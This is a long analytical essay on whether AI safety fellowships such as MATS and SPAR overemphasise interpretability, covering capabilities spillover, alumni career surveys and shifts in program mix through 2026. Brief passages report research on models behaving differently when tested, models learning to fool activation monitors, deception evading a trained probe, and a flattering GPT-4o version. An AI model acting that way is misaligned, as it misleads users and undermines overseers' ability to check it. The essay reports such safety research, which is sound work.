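Around the end of 2024, Segerie reviewed his *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* claim by claim and marked how confident he still was in each. He was more than 90% confident that he had been right to want more diverse research, and he was glad that MATS, ARENA and ML4Good had broadened what they taught.

He was less sure of his central argument, that people can usually do better without interpretability, and gave it a probability of only 30–70%. He leaned towards it because he could not name a mechanistic technique that beat older methods on a realistic task, although he mentioned a company's claim to have beaten them with sparse autoencoders. He had become more optimistic about progress in interpretability, and admitted he had been dismissing Ngo's main point, the value of scientific understanding.

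He raised his estimate of v for interpretability but kept his view about where people should go, because he thought most of the alternatives he had recommended had advanced a lot and had improved safety more than interpretability had. He had reasons to see the comparison that way, since he was judging his own predictions and his organisation did the kind of work he favoured.

His success stories also make his advice less certain for later trainees. He noted that benchmarks for dangerous capabilities barely existed when he wrote the essay and that evaluations had since become an important field. As more people joined that field, each new person had less to add. Even if his advice was right for a trainee choosing between interpretability and evaluations in 2023, it could have been wrong two years later.

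### What Ngo and Nanda concluded

Ngo conceded that junior researchers "probably" overweighted interpretability, though he relied on Segerie's figures, which came mainly from one ARENA round and a series of hackathons. He also called the agenda the "clear best bet" for a principled understanding of deep learning and thought this was enough to recommend it. The two positions are consistent, since an agenda can be the most valuable in the field and still have so many newcomers that the next one should go elsewhere.

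Some people who want basic science doubt that interpretability is the best way to do it. Another reader told Ngo that anyone who wants a theory of deep learning should work on one directly, and that alignment researchers paid too little attention to the mathematical theories academics had already proposed. In the reader's view, interpretability could then show where those theories fail. Ngo doubted that such theories could explain much without a link to how the real world is structured. If the reader is right, some interpretability trainees who were strong in mathematics and wanted to understand neural networks should have worked on theory instead.

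Two years later, Nanda told 80,000 Hours that people should expect mechanistic interpretability to be "disproportionately oversubscribed" compared with other safety research. He has trained many people in the subject himself, but he thought a bias towards one field leads to a systematically bad use of resources. He also said that safety as a whole had far too few people, and he wanted more talented researchers in every part of it, including interpretability. On this view, interpretability has too many people relative to control, though it still has too few relative to the rest of the AI industry.

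The second comparison matters for a newcomer who would otherwise leave safety, but the first is more relevant for a program with a fixed number of places. Nanda gave no figures for either, so his verdict is an expert's judgment. He has an interest in recruiting good people to interpretability, which makes his admission that it is oversubscribed more credible.

*SAE vs. RepE* quotes an article that goes further than Nanda, calling the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent" after a decade of effort and warning against investing too much in mechanistic work. The article favours representation engineering, which looks for meaning in patterns of activity across a network instead of in single neurons or circuits. MATS's broad interpretability category would probably include this. If every mechanistic fellow had switched to it, the mechanistic share of the talks in early 2024 would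 have fallen from 37% to zero, while the broad share could have stayed at 52%.

*Against blanket arguments against interpretability* defends the field against essays like Segerie's by trying to rebut the claim that interpretability won't noticeably improve safety in the vast majority of plausible futures. If the rebuttal succeeds, v is well above zero, but an agenda with 100 people may still not need another.

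### What a program can do when trainees can't simply switch

The illustration wrongly assumes that researchers are interchangeable. By the table's figures, a trainee who would be less than 60% as productive in the smaller agenda should join the larger one, because 60% of 0.05 is 0.03. Nanda said he would be sad if someone who was slightly too weak for control but solid at interpretability tried only control and failed. He thinks people are bad at judging where they fit.

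Nanda pointed out that hiring and mentoring limit how fast a subfield can grow, so redirecting applicants doesn't create places for them. A program therefore has most influence when it decides which mentors to accept and how many places each one gets. If a good control mentor has room for another fellow, the program can give the next place to control instead of interpretability. If the only available mentor works on interpretability, the alternative is to leave the place empty and save about $40,800, the cost Kidd gave for an additional MATS fellow. An interpretability place could then be worth funding even in an oversupplied agenda, unless the program or its donors had a better use for the money. This argument became weaker for MATS once it had more would-be mentors than it could take.

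Programs can also make other subjects easier to choose. Ngo attributed interpretability's popularity to a lack of promising alternatives, so he thought the best remedy was for someone to explain clearly why other directions are worth pursuing. Nanda noticed that few people talked about research aimed directly at making AI systems safe. His examples were ways to supervise models on tasks that people can't easily check, and defences against deliberate attempts to make models misbehave. Good introductions to these subjects would require few resources from a program and wouldn't push anyone out of interpretability.

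Fellows who are unsure could try two subjects before committing to a stream, as those in MATS's largest group stream did in summer 2026. If people who have already trained in interpretability don't get a place, a program can pass their work on to other mentors. A few of Nanda's trainees have found other mentors, so at least some of the people Segerie worried about can move without starting again.

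## Whether the training feeds work on AI capabilities

Interpretability training could speed up capabilities work in two ways. Some trainees who leave interpretability also leave AI safety, and knowing how neural networks work can help them get jobs making those networks more powerful. Trainees also publish their findings, which anyone who builds models can read.

### The rocket analogy

*A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* (2024), by a writer who uses the name plex, compares interpretability to the American space program, which took 4.4% of the federal budget at its peak. A friend had told plex that the program got so much money because landing a rocket at a chosen spot on the Moon takes much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. Plex suspected that interpretability had grown for a similar reason. A company that can see part of what happens inside a network can find inefficiencies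 and better judge new ideas for improving it. Commercial pressure could then draw idealistic people into useful product research while they believed they were working purely on safety.

Plex extended the criticism to training programs. In plex's view, many of them prepare people for well-paid, prestigious jobs and treat this as a sign that they are reducing risk. In the post, plex advises researchers to ask who will cite their work rather than whether they can imagine a good use for it.

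Readers found problems with the history. Less than half of the Apollo budget went on launch vehicles, and a similar amount went on spacecraft, which were of little use for delivering nuclear weapons. NASA also tended to modify existing military rockets, so much of the technology passed from the military to NASA. One person accepted in reply that most of NASA's work had no direct military use, but guessed that its budget would have been far smaller without the overlap.

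The analogy has a similar weakness when applied to interpretability. A subject can be popular and commercially useful without one causing the other, and interpretability's clear projects and quick feedback already explain much of its popularity, as plex agreed. In a later review of the post, plex mostly stood by its main claim, that interpretability isn't enough to prevent a catastrophe and could greatly advance capabilities.

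### Career capital for ordinary machine learning jobs

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought the main commercial incentive came from the researchers rather than their discoveries. He argued that mechanistic interpretability prepares people for a standard machine learning job better than any other alignment research does. He was confident that a significant share of young researchers chose it partly because the skills and credentials would also get them hired outside AI safety.

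A sceptic in the discussion asked whether Habryka was making a claim about newcomers or about companies. The sceptic thought newcomers might well choose interpretability to move later into a well-paid job, but doubted that Anthropic and Google DeepMind were doing interpretability to train future capabilities staff.

Habryka believed both. He thought the companies liked supporting interpretability internships and MATS streams because these programs fitted their existing recruitment, the companies knew how to judge the work, and they expected the people they hired to be more likely to move into capabilities later. The sceptic replied that DeepMind certainly didn't fund Nanda's stream directly and that probably nobody there was thinking about turning interpretability staff into capabilities staff. They found this motive more plausible for junior hiring on Anthropic's interpretability team.

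MATS's accounts list no cash donations from AI companies, which supports the sceptic on direct funding. But companies do contribute their employees' time as mentors, and Habryka was confident that DeepMind would be less happy about this if the fellows' work didn't impress machine learning researchers. The sceptic thought DeepMind gave ordinary employees a lot of freedom, in which case letting them mentor reveals little about its recruitment plans. Another participant said this freedom had shrunk considerably since DeepMind merged with Google Brain, Google's other main AI laboratory.

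Habryka's claim about skills is doubtful too. Interpretability is better preparation for an engineering job than governance or abstract theory, but not obviously better than control or evaluations. MATS's control streams look for software engineering skills much more than its interpretability streams do, so moving places from interpretability to control might produce more people a capabilities team would want to hire.

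Someone else asked Habryka why the causation couldn't run the other way, with people who already know machine learning choosing interpretability because it suits them. MATS's description of its fellows fits this explanation. In 2023, MATS reported that the median fellow was a master's or PhD student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and that only 10% were undergraduates. It believed most would have worked in AI or machine learning without the program. Fellows who already knew machine learning might become interested in interpretability through MATS but only slightly more valuable to an ordinary employer.

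MATS also tried to put off people who mainly wanted a career in industry. It advertised mostly through AI safety groups and websites, asked applicants hard questions about safety, and paid much less than the median fellow could have earned in an industry internship. It has since raised its stipends, which may have made pay less of a deterrent. Applicants can also learn good answers to the safety questions, so the questions are better at excluding people who know nothing about the subject than people who don't care about it.

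### How many alumni work on capabilities

Kidd reported in 2024 that 3.7% of surveyed MATS alumni were working on AI capabilities, which would be only about eight people even if every alumnus had answered. He mentioned one alumnus who had joined a capabilities team at a large AI company and moved to safety projects as soon as possible.

Other figures range from 1.4% to perhaps 10%, partly because they count different things:

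| Source | People covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kidd, 2024 | Surveyed MATS alumni | 3.7% on capabilities |
| *MATS alumni impact analysis*, 2024 | 72 alumni of the first four programs | 1.4% on capabilities |
| Clay, 2025 | 647 participants and alumni of nine fellowships | About 4.5% at frontier labs, outside safety teams |
| MATS comment, after November 2025 | MATS alumni | One in capabilities for every eight in safety |

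The 1.4% is one person. MATS also gave the job descriptions of three alumni who chose the capabilities category, two of whom replied too late to be included in the statistics. One was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which works on the stage where a model learns from huge amounts of text. Another did both alignment and pretraining at Anthropic. The third was at a startup incubator, working on companies meant to improve AI safety, which many people wouldn't call capabilities work. If there were no other late replies, including these two would raise the share to 3 in 74, or 4%.

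These surveys probably undercount capabilities workers. Only 46% of alumni answered the survey that produced the 1.4% figure, and alumni who joined capabilities teams have a reason not to tell a safety program. If the 85 people who didn't reply were ten times as likely to work on capabilities as those who did, the true share would have been about 8%. Even if the respondents were a random sample, one case in 72 is compatible with a share as high as 7.5%.

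Clay's estimate avoids this problem because he looked people up himself. When a reader asked how many fellows were now in capabilities roles, he estimated around 30, excluding anyone explicitly on a frontier lab's safety team. Some of the 30 may work in policy, security or operations, and the estimate leaves out capabilities staff at smaller companies. The nine fellowships also include governance and journalism programs, whose alumni are less likely to be offered jobs building models.

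The least reassuring figure is the ratio of eight to one, which a MATS staff member gave from the program's records of alumni careers in a discussion about whether training programs do more good than harm. If the ratio applies to the roughly 80% of alumni whom MATS counts as working in AI safety, about 10% of alumni, or 45 people, work on capabilities. If it covers only people with an employer, and they make up about half of all alumni, as in the 2024 survey, the share is closer to 6%. Both estimates are higher than the 3.7% that Kidd gave earlier.

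In its survey from the third quarter of 2025, MATS asked whether alumni worked at a frontier lab but did not separate safety jobs from capabilities jobs, so the survey doesn't settle whether the training feeds capabilities work. None of the figures separate interpretability fellows from the rest, so they can't be used to test Habryka's claim that interpretability makes it especially easy to leave safety. MATS could test it by publishing the share of alumni in capabilities jobs for each research subject, with separate figures for those who had worked as machine learning engineers before they joined.

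A job title is also only a rough guide to someone's effect. Some alumni counted as working on safety may spend their time on work that mainly improves products, and the surveys can't detect this. Kidd was sympathetic to the concern that well-meaning young researchers might change their values inside a large AI company, or find it hard to raise the alarm there, and MATS responded by planning a workshop on safety culture in AI companies for summer 2024.

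### Induction heads, H3 and Hyena

The usual example of interpretability helping capabilities is the discovery of induction heads, which Anthropic researchers described in 2022. An induction head is an attention head that continues patterns from earlier in a text. Suppose "Alex Hart" appears in a story, and later "Alex" appears again. The head finds the word that came right after "Alex" earlier, "Hart", and raises its score as the next word. It relies on another head in an earlier layer, which has marked each word with the one before it.

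This matters for efficiency because attention takes a lot of computation in long texts. A transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a text of 10,000 tokens needs about 50 million comparisons in each head, and one of 20,000 needs about 200 million. State space models avoid this by reading a text in order and keeping a running summary of fixed size. Doubling the length only doubles the computation, but the summary can lose exact details, such as a surname from several pages earlier.

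The designers of H3, a state space model from 2022, tested earlier models of this kind on small artificial tasks, including one based on what induction heads do. They found that the earlier models were bad at recalling particular tokens and at comparing tokens across a text, so they built H3 to do both. Hyena, a related design, followed in 2023. Plex quotes Hyena's creators as crediting "evaluation on mechanistic interpretability benchmarks" along with a few simple design principles.

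Interpretability therefore made a real but limited contribution to both designs. It gave the designers a test of what a model should be able to do, which they could use without examining the internals of their new models. Segerie has also questioned how much credit interpretability deserves for the original finding. Researchers could already see that models suddenly got better at copying during training, because they regularly measured the models' errors and asked them to repeat random sequences. In his account, interpretability added only the observation that induction heads appeared at the same time.

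Christopher Potts of Stanford University gives interpretability more credit. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), he names two efficient designs, H3 and BASED, as improvements that came from the discovery of induction heads. The more sceptical participants in the discussion of plex's post would probably accept that history but doubt its importance. One of them thought a paper introducing a technique was poor evidence that the technique was any good, and expected most proposals for more efficient attention to be disappointing.

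### Whether the influence is too diffuse to trace

The same participant didn't think anyone had yet used interpretability "to make any major counterfactual contribution to capabilities". This is compatible with small contributions, and with major ones that other researchers would soon have made anyway.

Plex asked how anyone could be sure they knew about such contributions, and suggested steering vectors as a possible counterexample. A steering vector is a set of numbers added to a model's activations to change its behaviour, for example to make it more polite. The participant replied that steering with sparse autoencoders wasn't clearly more useful than other steering methods.

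Another reader thought the main effect was on how people think about deep learning, which a search for a single invention would miss. The reader argued that the work of Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, had influenced a huge number of people in this way, and that some of them had probably made better decisions about capabilities as a result. The reader compared it to a popular linear algebra textbook, which must have helped machine learning research even though nobody can name a result that depended on it.

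The participant who had denied any major contribution asked for an example of interpretability changing researchers' intuitions about capabilities, and believed that the most important intuitions came from elsewhere. The reply also exposed a problem for plex's theory that commercial pressure explains the field's growth. If the benefits are spread so thinly that nobody can trace them, a company gets little reward for paying for them. The textbook's defender answered that successful companies often invest in work that takes years to pay off, and that safety research can help them attract staff and look responsible to regulators.

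Diffuse influence is plausible, but a claim of harm based on it is almost impossible to test. The claim is also a weaker objection to training programs than to interpretability as a whole. Olah's ideas reached capabilities researchers through widely read articles and his position at a leading company. Most fellows study small models for a few months using existing methods. They are much less likely to change how the field thinks, although one exception among a program's hundreds of alumni would be enough for the program to have that effect.

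### Using interpretability to improve models

The case against interpretability has in one respect become stronger since 2024, because some of its own researchers now want it to improve models. In his essay, Potts urged the field to produce more concrete improvements to models and to "diversify away from AI safety". He wrote it for an August 2025 meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic organised on the next five years of interpretability.

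Potts also argued that interpretability research had already improved AI capabilities many times. In 2013, two researchers invented a way to see which parts of an image a network was responding to and used it to design a record-breaking image classifier. More recently, researchers found that adding a few spare tokens, called registers, improved the performance of image models. Potts also credits the study of how transformers track word order with making today's long inputs possible.

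He was much less impressed by the results for safety, which he thought had come mostly from testing behaviour, adjusting training and designing software well. His example was a version of GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. OpenAI found the problem in the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as was publicly known, nobody had found a circuit responsible for the flattery.

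If Potts is right on both points, interpretability had helped capabilities more than safety by 2025, the reverse of what its funders wanted. But he defines interpretability so broadly that it includes informal analysis engineers do while trying to improve a model, which would happen without any safety program. Most of his examples are therefore poor evidence about the effects of training people at MATS. He also wanted to defend the field against the charge that it was useless, so he had a reason to count its successes generously.

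Goodfire has since explicitly aimed to use interpretability to guide what models learn during training. This could improve safety by letting a developer see an unwanted trait forming and remove it before release. The same control would also be very valuable commercially, since a model that stops inventing facts is safer and easier to sell.

Critics worry about faster progress, but also that training models against interpretability tools could make the tools less reliable. Suppose a developer trains a linear probe to detect deception, then penalises the model whenever the probe finds any. The model can avoid the penalty by becoming honest, or by deceiving people in a way the probe doesn't recognise. Segerie's 2023 essay repeats an older warning that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability". A developer could keep some probes out of training and use them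 only as checks, but repeatedly adjusting the training in response to their results would gradually turn them into another training signal.

Interpretability could advance capabilities most dangerously if it fully succeeded. Segerie thought that if researchers could rewrite GPT-4 as readable code, they would also be able to make it far more efficient, and an AI system might be able to improve itself in the same way. Even the participant who denied that interpretability had made any major contribution to capabilities expected it to start helping as it got better. It was unclear whether it would help more than direct capabilities work, since trying to understand how models work had historically been less productive than other approaches.

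Other safety research has the same problem. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that "all safety work is capabilities work". His example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes it towards the kind they prefer. Safety researchers developed it to make models follow human intentions, but it also made chatbots useful enough to attract huge investment. Kidd was evenly split on whether it had been good, but thought someone else would soon have invented it. One advantage of interpretability is that researchers can do excellent work on openly available models without building more powerful ones.

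### When the harm would exceed the benefit

In 2023, MATS responded to the worry that training supplies people to capabilities work. It roughly estimated that one additional typical fellow working on safety was worth five to ten additional typical capabilities researchers, because most capabilities researchers did work with little effect, such as image generation, and safety had more easy problems left. The MATS staff member who gave the ratio of eight to one has since suggested that one safety researcher might offset about 100 capabilities researchers, though they also considered ten a reasonable estimate.

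These are guesses by people who run a training program, but the calculation is useful because it shows how wrong they would have to be. Let *h* be the harm done by one additional capabilities researcher, as a multiple of the good done by one additional safety researcher. MATS's 2023 estimate puts *h* between 0.1 and 0.2. Let *a* be the share of alumni in safety who wouldn't be there without the program, and *b* the same share for those in capabilities. With eight people in safety for each one in capabilities, the program does more harm than good if:

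h > 8 × a / b

Nobody has measured *a* or *b*, so the values here are only illustrations:

| Safety alumni who wouldn't otherwise be in safety (*a*) | Capabilities alumni who wouldn't otherwise be in capabilities (*b*) | Harm exceeds benefit if *h* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 40 |
| 100% | 100% | 8 |
| 10% | 50% | 1.6 |

MATS believes that most fellows would have worked in AI anyway, which suggests that *b* is low. But *a* could be low too, since 30% of alumni in the 2024 survey would have attended without any stipend, and people with that much commitment might have found another way into safety. Even in the last row, the program would do net harm only if *h* were at least eight times MATS's 2023 estimate.

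That could still happen if a few people have most of the impact. MATS's estimate is for a typical capabilities researcher, but someone on a frontier company's pretraining team may speed up progress far more than someone working on image generation. The two Anthropic alumni in the 2024 survey both worked on pretraining.

The sum also leaves out any companies that training programs help to create. A Coefficient Giving staff member argues in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that efforts to bring people into the field have been extremely valuable. One commenter pointed out that such efforts, loosely defined, had led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that counting these companies would probably make the total effect strongly negative. Another thought that anyone who counted harms so broadly had to count benefits just as broadly, and that new programs would advance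 capabilities much less now that AI attracts so much money and interest from elsewhere.

Published findings could change the result more than career moves do. The formula counts everyone in a safety job as doing good, but their research might also help companies build stronger models sooner. If this cancelled half of the research's value, every threshold in the table would fall by half. If it cancelled all of the value, the program would do harm even if hardly any alumni took capabilities jobs. For that to happen with interpretability projects at MATS, fellows' findings would have to give AI companies something important that their own researchers wouldn't soon have discovered, and help capabilities more than safety. No one in the 2024 discussion named a fellow's project that had done this.

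## How programs moved away from interpretability after 2024

In its review of the winter 2023–24 program, MATS concluded that it had put too much emphasis on mechanistic interpretability, which featured in 37% of the closing talks. It planned to reduce that share and support more work on evaluations, control and scalable oversight (finding ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people can't easily check). It also planned to create an advisory board of senior researchers to help choose mentors.

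MATS then set targets for summer 2024 that would reduce interpretability, broadly defined, from 44% to 35% of fellows' research and raise oversight and control from 17% to 27%. Interpretability would still be the largest subject. Evaluations and demonstrations would fall from 18% to 17%, despite the plan to expand them. The targets depended on mentor availability as well as MATS's priorities.

### MATS's mix from summer 2024 to early 2026

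The number of mechanistic interpretability mentors rose that summer. One mentor in the program counted 11 among 39, compared with about 8 of 23 the winter before. Their share fell from 35% to 28% because MATS added even more mentors in other subjects. With the three borderline cases that the count left out, interpretability had 36% of the mentors, close to the target for fellows. MATS says the cohort had about 90 fellows and lists mechanistic interpretability first among their subjects, but doesn't give the share of fellows in each subject, so it is unclear whether it met its targets.

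The later figures show a much larger drop, followed by a partial recovery:

| Program | Interpretability | Oversight and control | Evaluations | What is counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 44% | 17% | 18% | Fellows' research |
| Summer 2024 (target) | 35% | 27% | 17% | Fellows' research |
| Winter 2024–25 | 23% | 31% | 22% | Fellows, by mentor's track |
| Summer 2025 | 15% | 30% | 20% | Posters |
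| Early 2026 | 26% | 18% | 27% | Kidd's estimate |

The winter 2024–25 program was the first to use the advisory board, and MATS says it deliberately cut interpretability's share. Oversight and control overtook interpretability as the largest subject.

MATS (2025) published abstracts of 71 research posters from summer 2025, 11 of them in the interpretability track. Of the 88 fellows named on the posters, 16 (about 18%) were named on interpretability posters, and Nanda supervised eight of those. In the winter of 2023–24, about 28 fellows had worked on interpretability, 18 of them with mentors other than Nanda. The number of interpretability fellows therefore fell by more than 40%, and by more than half outside Nanda's stream, while the program grew from 63 fellows to 98.

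In January 2026, Kidd gave The Cognitive Revolution rough percentages for the current program, with interpretability back at about a quarter. The interviewer had asked about mentors, but Kidd didn't say whether his figures covered mentors or fellows. If they are comparable with the poster counts, the share for oversight and control fell about as much in half a year as the share for interpretability rose. Changes that fast may partly reflect how MATS sorted the projects.

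Measuring from the winter 2023–24 cohort also exaggerates the decline. Mechanistic interpretability accounted for only about a fifth of MATS projects in summer 2023, so its share that winter may have been a peak rather than the norm.

### The summer 2026 streams

MATS has since replaced its tracks, and interpretability no longer has its own. The old tracks, such as interpretability and evaluations, grouped projects by how they were supposed to reduce risk. Kidd said the new tracks reflect the kind of work and the kind of person who does it. Most interpretability streams are now in a large empirical track with control and evaluations, while the theory of mechanistic interpretability is in the theory track.

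The unsigned analysis of MATS application data sorts 34 empirical streams from summer 2026 by subject:

| | Interpretability | Evaluations | Oversight and control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streams | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Applicants | 604 | 699 | 627 |
| Applicants per stream | 76 | 64 | 48 |
| Applicants ranked by at least one stream | 6.8% | 8.6% | 9.4% |

One stream appears under both interpretability and control. The other three streams covered security and miscellaneous work.

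Interpretability had about 57% more applicants per stream than oversight and control, and its applicants were the least likely to be ranked. This suggests that interpretability places were still the hardest to get. But the analysis counted each applicant once per subject, even if they applied to several streams in that subject. The true number of applications per stream was therefore higher, and the differences between subjects may have been larger or smaller.

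The applicant counts are also weak evidence of which subject people preferred. According to MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 804 people reached the stage where they chose streams. The counts for the three subjects add up to 1,930, so at least 322 people applied to all three, and many applicants seem to have tried for any suitable mentor.

Interpretability accounts for 8 of the 34 streams, or 24%, but this isn't directly comparable with the 44% from early 2024. The older figure covers fellows' research across the whole program, while the newer one counts streams regardless of how many fellows they have, and leaves out governance, theory and Nanda's stream. Including Nanda's stream would raise the share of streams only to 26%, but it would raise the share of fellows by more, because he planned to take about eight.

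Some of the sorting also required judgment. One stream covered capability evaluations, control and monitoring, and the analysis placed it under evaluations because its mentor had listed that category first.

Interpretability streams ranked 41 (22%) of the 189 applicants ranked by any stream in any track. The share among actual fellows could be somewhat higher, because not every ranked applicant got an offer and the 41 exclude Nanda's own choices.

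MATS may be training as many people in interpretability as before, or more, even though the subject's share of fellows has fallen. If a quarter of the 120 places planned for summer 2026 went to interpretability, it would have 30 fellows, slightly more than in the winter of 2023–24. According to MATS (2026), the extra cohort in autumn 2026 added new tracks on biosecurity and on founding organisations and building up the field. Growth in subjects like these lowers interpretability's share even if no interpretability mentors leave.

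### ARENA, SPAR and a bootcamp in Oxford

ARENA acknowledged in 2023 that its course could be more balanced. By the spring of 2025, it was using the timetable it kept in 2026, in which one of the three required teaching weeks covered transformers and mechanistic interpretability. Students spent part of that week learning how transformers work, so interpretability had less than a third of the required teaching time.

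In 2023, Segerie counted participants' final projects and found that 14 of 16 were about interpretability. The timetable doesn't show which final projects participants chose, so comparing it with that count can't show how much participants' interests changed.

SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is a part-time remote program in which newcomers work with a mentor for three months. It is now much broader than alignment. For autumn 2025, SPAR offered more than 80 projects, over 30 of them on policy, a share it had deliberately increased. For spring 2026, SPAR announced more than 130, including:

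- about 58 on alignment, evaluations and control
- about 45 on policy and governance
- about 21 on security
- 18 on mechanistic interpretability
- 11 on biosecurity

Mechanistic interpretability therefore made up at most 14% of SPAR's projects, close to the 17% at AI Safety Camp in 2024, a figure that also counted proposals. SPAR offered newcomers more than twice as many policy projects as mechanistic interpretability projects.

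Some introductory courses still centred on interpretability. OAISI advertised its two-week *Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford* in summer 2025 as ideal for people new to mechanistic interpretability. Students would build GPT-2 small, learn interpretability techniques and replicate important papers. Short courses can reuse ARENA's exercises even if the fellowships expand in other directions, so beginners may still learn interpretability first.

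### What happened to sparse autoencoders

Interpretability research was itself changing during this period. Much of the work in 2024 concerned sparse autoencoders, which describe a model's activation as a sum of a few features chosen from a very large set. An encoder calculates how strongly each feature is present, and a decoder uses the features to rebuild the activation:

f = ReLU(Ax + b)

x̂ = Cf + d

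Here x is the original activation, f is the list of feature strengths and x̂ is the rebuilt activation. Training sets the numbers in A, b, C and d, and ReLU turns any negative value into zero. In the standard version, training tries to make this quantity small:

|x − x̂|² + λ × (sum of the values in f)

The squared difference penalises inaccurate copies, and the sum penalises using many features. A larger λ gives fewer active features but a less accurate copy.

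The formula doesn't require a feature to correspond to an idea that a person would recognise. For example, an autoencoder for pictures of handwritten digits could store one feature for every picture in its training set. It could then reproduce each of those pictures perfectly with a single feature, but it would have memorised them instead of finding what they have in common.

In a paper from MATS's summer 2024 cohort, Kola Ayonrinde, Michael Pearce and Lee Sharkey addressed this problem by treating an autoencoder as a way to compress information. Under this approach, a good explanation has to be short as well as accurate. By this standard, the best features for handwritten digits were line segments, rather than memorised digits or tiny fragments.

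In another paper from the cohort, Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and colleagues wrote that researchers lacked good ways to tell whether one autoencoder was better than another. They proposed testing autoencoders on a classifier that has learned to rely on a misleading cue. Researchers switch off the autoencoder features that seem irrelevant to the classifier's real task. If the features separate concepts well, the classifier should stop relying on the misleading cue and keep the useful information.

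Sparse autoencoders had mixed results on practical tasks. Nanda's team at DeepMind gave research on them lower priority after disappointing results with classifiers. Lily Sun and Nick Jiang, two of his MATS fellows in summer 2025, had more encouraging results using them to explore large collections of text. The features helped them compare datasets, find correlations, group similar texts and search for particular ones, none of which requires a complete account of how a model works.

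### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

Nanda's interests had been changing since at least early 2025. In *MATS applications research directions I'm currently excited*, he encouraged applicants to study reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. He thought these models were important and poorly understood, and some were small enough for a newcomer to study. Later that year, Wiblin summarised Nanda as thinking that the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead", because Nanda no longer saw a way to understand deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

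On 1 December 2025, Nanda announced that his team had adopted what he called pragmatic interpretability. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he presented it as a move away from complete reverse engineering and towards safety problems in today's models.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends that researchers start with a problem that matters for safety and suits their team's skills. They then choose a proxy task, a measurable stand-in for the problem, and try the simplest methods on it, such as prompting, reading the chain of thought, probing and steering. They should design something more complicated only if these methods fail.

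A project by Andrew Qin and Tim Hua, two of Nanda's fellows in summer 2025, shows how a proxy task can work. They wanted to stop models from behaving differently during tests, so they first trained two models to behave differently during tests. They then changed the models' activations to suppress awareness of being tested. Because they had trained the difference in themselves, they could check whether the intervention made the models act as they did outside tests.

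In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh objects that this approach combines two goals that can conflict: understanding a model and improving a score. Interpretability methods, which use the model's internals, require more work than simple prompting but have to compete with it. If researchers continue only with methods that beat prompting, they may abandon ones that taught them more about the model.

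Yogesh's example is a technique in which one language model describes another's activations in words. Its developers warned that a description might include things that aren't in the activations, and that they couldn't tell which part of an activation had produced the description. A safety team might therefore be unable to trust the description, and a scientist would still not know how the described model works.

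This is a good reason not to judge all interpretability research by its score on a safety task. It is a weaker objection to Nanda's team, which wants to solve particular safety problems and should use prompting where it works just as well. But the pressure Yogesh describes may be stronger for trainees, because a method that performs worse than prompting after ten weeks is hard to turn into a paper.

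Other critics thought the change was overdue. After the announcement, a long-standing sceptic of mechanistic interpretability thanked Nanda for changing course openly, but called the outcome entirely foreseeable. The sceptic blamed a culture of "genius worship" for the approach's years of dominance.

### How much of the change is relabelling

Pragmatic interpretability makes it harder to count interpretability researchers. A fellow who tests how a model's behaviour depends on its chain of thought might be counted under interpretability or evaluations, and one who uses activations to catch a misbehaving model might be counted under interpretability or control.

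Among MATS's summer 2025 posters, a project's track did not always match its methods. Atticus Wang's project in the interpretability track used simple arrangements of language models to find biases in reward models, the models that score answers during training. Its abstract doesn't mention any work on a model's internals. In the evaluations track, Benjamin Sturgeon used probing and activation steering, both standard interpretability methods, to study how language models represent themselves. Alex Terre's project, in the oversight and control track, studied whether models can learn to fool monitors that read their activations.

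Fellows with the same mentor could also be in different tracks. Joe Benton's fellows had posters in the interpretability, evaluations, and oversight and control tracks. But the winter 2024–25 figures put every fellow in their mentor's track, so interpretability's share could change between these two cohorts even if fellows did the same kinds of work.

Going by the abstracts, at least four posters outside the interpretability track described work directly on activations or weights. Counting those four as interpretability would raise the track from 11 posters to 15, or 21% of all posters. Removing two interpretability posters that seem to concern only behaviour would instead lower it to 9, or 13%. The track would have needed 31 posters to match the 44% of early 2024. Relabelling can explain a few percentage points of the fall, but not most of it.

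At SPAR, the definition has a larger effect. The SPAR website lists 137 projects for spring 2026, and mentors could give each one several tags:

| Definition of interpretability | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tagged only as mechanistic interpretability | 7 | 5% |
| Any project with that tag | 19 | 14% |
| Also including developmental interpretability and chain of thought | 30 | 22% |

Of the 19 projects with the mechanistic tag, 12 also have another tag, such as AI control or evaluations. The broadest definition includes some doubtful cases, such as two projects on the reproducibility of models' calculations that carry the developmental interpretability tag. But the narrower definitions leave out "Interpreting latent reasoning", which studies models that reason in internal numbers instead of text and is tagged only as chain of thought.

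Broader definitions may also partly explain MATS's recovery to about 26% in early 2026. Nanda's stream counts as interpretability, but by 2025 he was setting a higher bar for applicants who submitted existing mechanistic work. He also reported that five of his eight fellows that summer had little previous experience of mechanistic interpretability. The MATS website lists the stream run by Arthur Conmy, Nanda's former fellow, under three labels: interpretability, control and monitoring, and methods for alignment training.

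Interpretability projects have changed more clearly in content than in number. In summer 2024, Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues worked out in detail how small networks perform a mathematical operation that two earlier papers had tried to explain. They turned their explanation into a proof that guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. A year later, none of the 11 abstracts in MATS's interpretability track mentioned tracing a circuit. Most were about behaviour in language models, such as reasoning, hidden knowledge or a chatbot's persona.

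### What caused the shift

MATS's choice of mentors greatly reduced interpretability's share of fellows. In winter 2024–25, interpretability researchers were 28% of the people who applied to mentor but only 18% of those accepted, according to *MATS mentor selection*. If MATS had accepted them at the same rate as everyone else, and mentors in each group had taken as many fellows as they actually did on average, interpretability would have had about 34% of the fellows instead of 23%. On these assumptions, selection accounts for about half of the fall from 44%. The rest reflects who applied to mentor, how many fellows they took and the change in how MATS counted them.

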